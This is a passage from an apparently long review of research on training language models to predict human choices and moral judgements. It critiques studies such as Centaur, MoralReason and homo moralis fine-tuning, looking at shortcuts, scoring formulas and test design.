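| Only the choices | A list of the keys the person had pressed | 2 of 4 |

In each of the first two conditions, Centaur also beat the original Llama on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand instructions. But it predicted significantly better with intact input than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information that the alterations removed.

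The list of key presses provides the clearest evidence of a shortcut. In a task with two options, someone might repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that uses only this habit to predict their choices would have a cross-entropy of 0.50, well below the 0.69 for random guessing, without any information about the options.

However, the cognitive models were not always hard to beat. In the preprint's table, the cognitive model for the gardening task has a score of 0.91, which is worse than always predicting 50%. Centaur's lead over the cognitive models was largest on Liu and Ding's four tasks, and a weak cognitive model makes that lead larger.

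The command to output J is also an odd test for a model trained to predict people. If the text shows that a participant has pressed other keys, the participant is clearly not obeying the command, and the best forecast of their next choice isn't J. A model that doesn't output J could therefore be predicting well. Centaur's forecast for the first choice would be more revealing, because no earlier choices would contradict the command.

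Press coverage made the experiment sound more damning than it was. The instruction concerned the letter J, and the researchers measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, correct or not. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* instead gives the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. The 64% that the article presents as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments comes from one study of economic games.

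Xie and Zhu had already raised a similar concern in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that Centaur could beat cognitive models without a description of the task, but did worse than those models on other tasks when it couldn't see the earlier choices. They attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices.

Live Science asked Centaur's creators, Binz and colleagues, about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication. Binz and colleagues' own paper had already reported that Centaur substantially exceeded the estimated noise ceiling in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. This was possible because the estimate treats each answer as independent of the earlier ones. When Centaur had to predict each answer without seeing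 the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models.

The habit of repeating a key should be much less useful in a moral survey that randomly varies which option is on the left, because earlier key presses alone would contain little information about the next one. A person's earlier answers would still be informative if the model could also see the dilemmas, since someone who has saved the younger group five times will probably do so again. Using those answers is a legitimate way to predict that person's choices, but it doesn't help with a new person's first answer. Testing Centaur on single dilemmas, with no earlier answers, would show how much it can predict from the moral content alone.

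It is also unclear how much a good language model gains from the ten million choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other language models on the treasure-hunting task, giving them information about its structure but not fine-tuning them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences weren't significant. But this was only one task, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good.

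### Training on a moral theory

Training can also aim at a particular way of deciding. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to teach Qwen3-4B, a small language model, three moral theories: utilitarianism, duty-based deontology, and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. The dilemmas came from an existing collection in which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma under each theory and picked an action, and its picks became the labels.

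An and Du trained a separate copy of the model for each theory using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. An answer earned 3 points if it chose the action with the right label, lost 1 point if it chose the other and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word associated with the theory, up to 2 points. This scoring rewarded the model for using a theory's vocabulary, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

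| Training | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450. Training on virtue ethics lowered the virtue score. An and Du suggest that the model already favoured virtue ethics, but the starting virtue score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

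These scores aren't percentages of correct answers. If s_f is the share of cases in which the model chooses the action that theory f recommends, the score is:

score_f = e^(s_f/τ) / Σ e^(s_g/τ)

The sum covers all three theories, and a smaller τ exaggerates the differences between their scores. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model that made the utilitarian choice in 70% of cases, the deontological choice in 30% and the virtuous choice in 32% would get a utilitarian score of 0.96. The gains are therefore real shifts towards a theory, but the number of correct answers may have changed much less.

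The test cases were also close to the training cases. An and Du took a list of 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, trained on the first 119 and tested on the last 50. They call the test out-of-distribution because it uses different dilemmas, but both parts have the same source, format and labeller, so it is a held-out test of new cases. They also reported each model's best test score during training. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through and then declined, so its reported gain of 0.450 is probably somewhat too high.

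A simple shortcut might have produced part of the improvement. In the three dilemmas that An and Du print as examples, the first option is to hold back and the second is to kill an enemy, shoot an attacker or help a parent die. If most of the dilemmas follow this pattern, a model could raise its utilitarian score by choosing to act more often, or even by choosing the second option more often. Swapping the order of the options would test for a bias towards the second one. Testing for a bias towards action would require dilemmas in which holding back produces the most good.

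Even a perfect score would not show that the model can predict people's choices, because the labels come from one language model's application of a theory. An and Du also deliberately chose dilemmas on which people disagree, so a model that always gives the utilitarian answer will be wrong about everyone who chooses otherwise.

### Preferences learned from money games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences carry over to a much less similar setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of solved economic games, in which players decide whether to cooperate, trust each other with money or accept an unequal split. One version learned the choices of a purely self-interested player. The other learned those of *homo moralis*, a player who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same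 way.

In its standard form, *homo moralis* assigns this value to doing x when the other player does y:

u = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here π is the player's own payoff, and κ is the weight on the moral consideration. Suppose two players each get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $5. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4κ. A player with κ above 0.5 will therefore cooperate, and a purely self-interested player (κ = 0) will defect.

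Lu and colleagues then asked the models about self-driving cars. Both versions endorsed saving the greater number of lives, but they differed on whether they would buy a car designed to do this. The self-interested version became less willing when family members would be at risk, while the moral version's willingness stayed the same. The original GPT-4o consistently put others before itself.

The difference between the two versions suggests that they learned something more general than how to play the games. The change of setting is also larger than in An and Du's test. But Lu and colleagues wanted a model to follow a chosen preference consistently, which can make it worse at predicting people. If people approve of a car that saves the most lives but wouldn't put their own children in it, a model that applies one principle to both questions will get one of them wrong.

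### Rewarding good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether a model that argues better also judges better. They used Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, and 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. A larger model formalised the two duties in each dilemma, and a logic program checked that the formalised duties couldn't both be fulfilled. Gemma argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, writing eight answers for each perspective. It then compared every pair of its own answers in both orders and chose the better argument.

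They converted these comparisons into a strength s for each answer. The probability that answer i beats answer j is:

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + νe^(sⱼ))

The parameter ν is greater than 1, which leaves some probability for ties. If two answers are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins 40% of the time and they tie 20% of the time. A preference that reversed when the answers swapped places counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of answer that won.

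When the untrained model compared two human-written arguments and preferred the same one in both orders, its preference matched people's 78.5% of the time. The reward was therefore a reasonable measure of how good an argument seems to people. The table shows results on material unlike the training dilemmas. The last column is for the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

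| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not reported |

Training more than halved the number of reversals, but the model still often agreed with whoever was telling the story. Its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.8. After training, it also used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may learn to rely on whatever premises the user supplies, but they haven't tested this explanation.

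After training, the model gave more consistent verdicts but was less consistent when it compared human-written arguments. Swapping the order of two arguments reversed its preference in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

The study is weaker evidence about predicting people's moral judgements. Choosing a fable's moral depends partly on understanding an allegory, and only one answer per fable is scored as correct. People disagree about the dilemmas with swapped options, so giving the same verdict after the swap does not show whether a model can predict how people will split. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, once for each version of the method, so the fall in accuracy might not occur in a larger model or with a different judge.

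### Human-like similarities between acts

A model that has seen only a few judgements must decide which of them are relevant to a new case. One simple method predicts the rating of a new act x from the ratings yᵢ of known acts:

prediction = Σ k(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ k(x, xᵢ)

Here k measures how similar two acts are. Suppose people rate hiding a friend's birthday present at +1 and stealing her birthday money at −3, and the new act is hiding her medicine. A model that compares wording might give the new act a similarity of 0.8 to hiding the present and 0.2 to stealing the money, and so predict +0.2. If people see hiding the medicine as much closer to the theft, a model that follows their judgments might reverse the similarities and predict −2.2 from the same two examples.

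For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) collected people's ratings of short descriptions of acts, and judgements from people and language models of how similar the acts were. Simulated learners then chose acts one at a time and received rewards based on people's ratings. Learners whose measures of similarity were closer to people's made fewer bad choices while learning and generalised better to acts they hadn't tried. The researchers found the same pattern for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

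This fits Liu, Jiang and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning on moral foundations gave poor results because language models represent texts as similar when their wording occurs in similar contexts. But a language model whose similarities are more human-like may also be better in other ways, such as understanding the descriptions. Comparing different language models can't separate these explanations. The acts also came from a single set, so the experiment doesn't show whether human-like similarities would help with longer stories or conflicts between several people.

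Training on human choices might make a model's representations more human-like, but the evidence from Centaur is limited and none of it concerns moral judgement. Binz and colleagues used the internal values of Centaur and Llama to predict the brain activity of 94 people doing the treasure-hunting task. Centaur's values gave better predictions than Llama's, and were most accurate in the left motor cortex. The participants pressed buttons with their right hands, so this may only reflect Centaur's ability to predict which button they would press.

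When people simply read sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by only 0.007. Da Pelo and colleagues also report that models not fine-tuned on the treasure-hunting task can closely match brain activity.

A more direct test would use people's judgements of which moral situations are alike. Researchers could teach one copy of a language model to match these judgements, then train it and a second copy on the same small set of moral ratings. If the first copy then predicted new people's ratings of unfamiliar situations more accurately, its advantage couldn't come from a larger model or more moral ratings. To rule out a general benefit of extra training, the second copy could first learn an equal number of similarity judgements about an unrelated subject, such as furniture.
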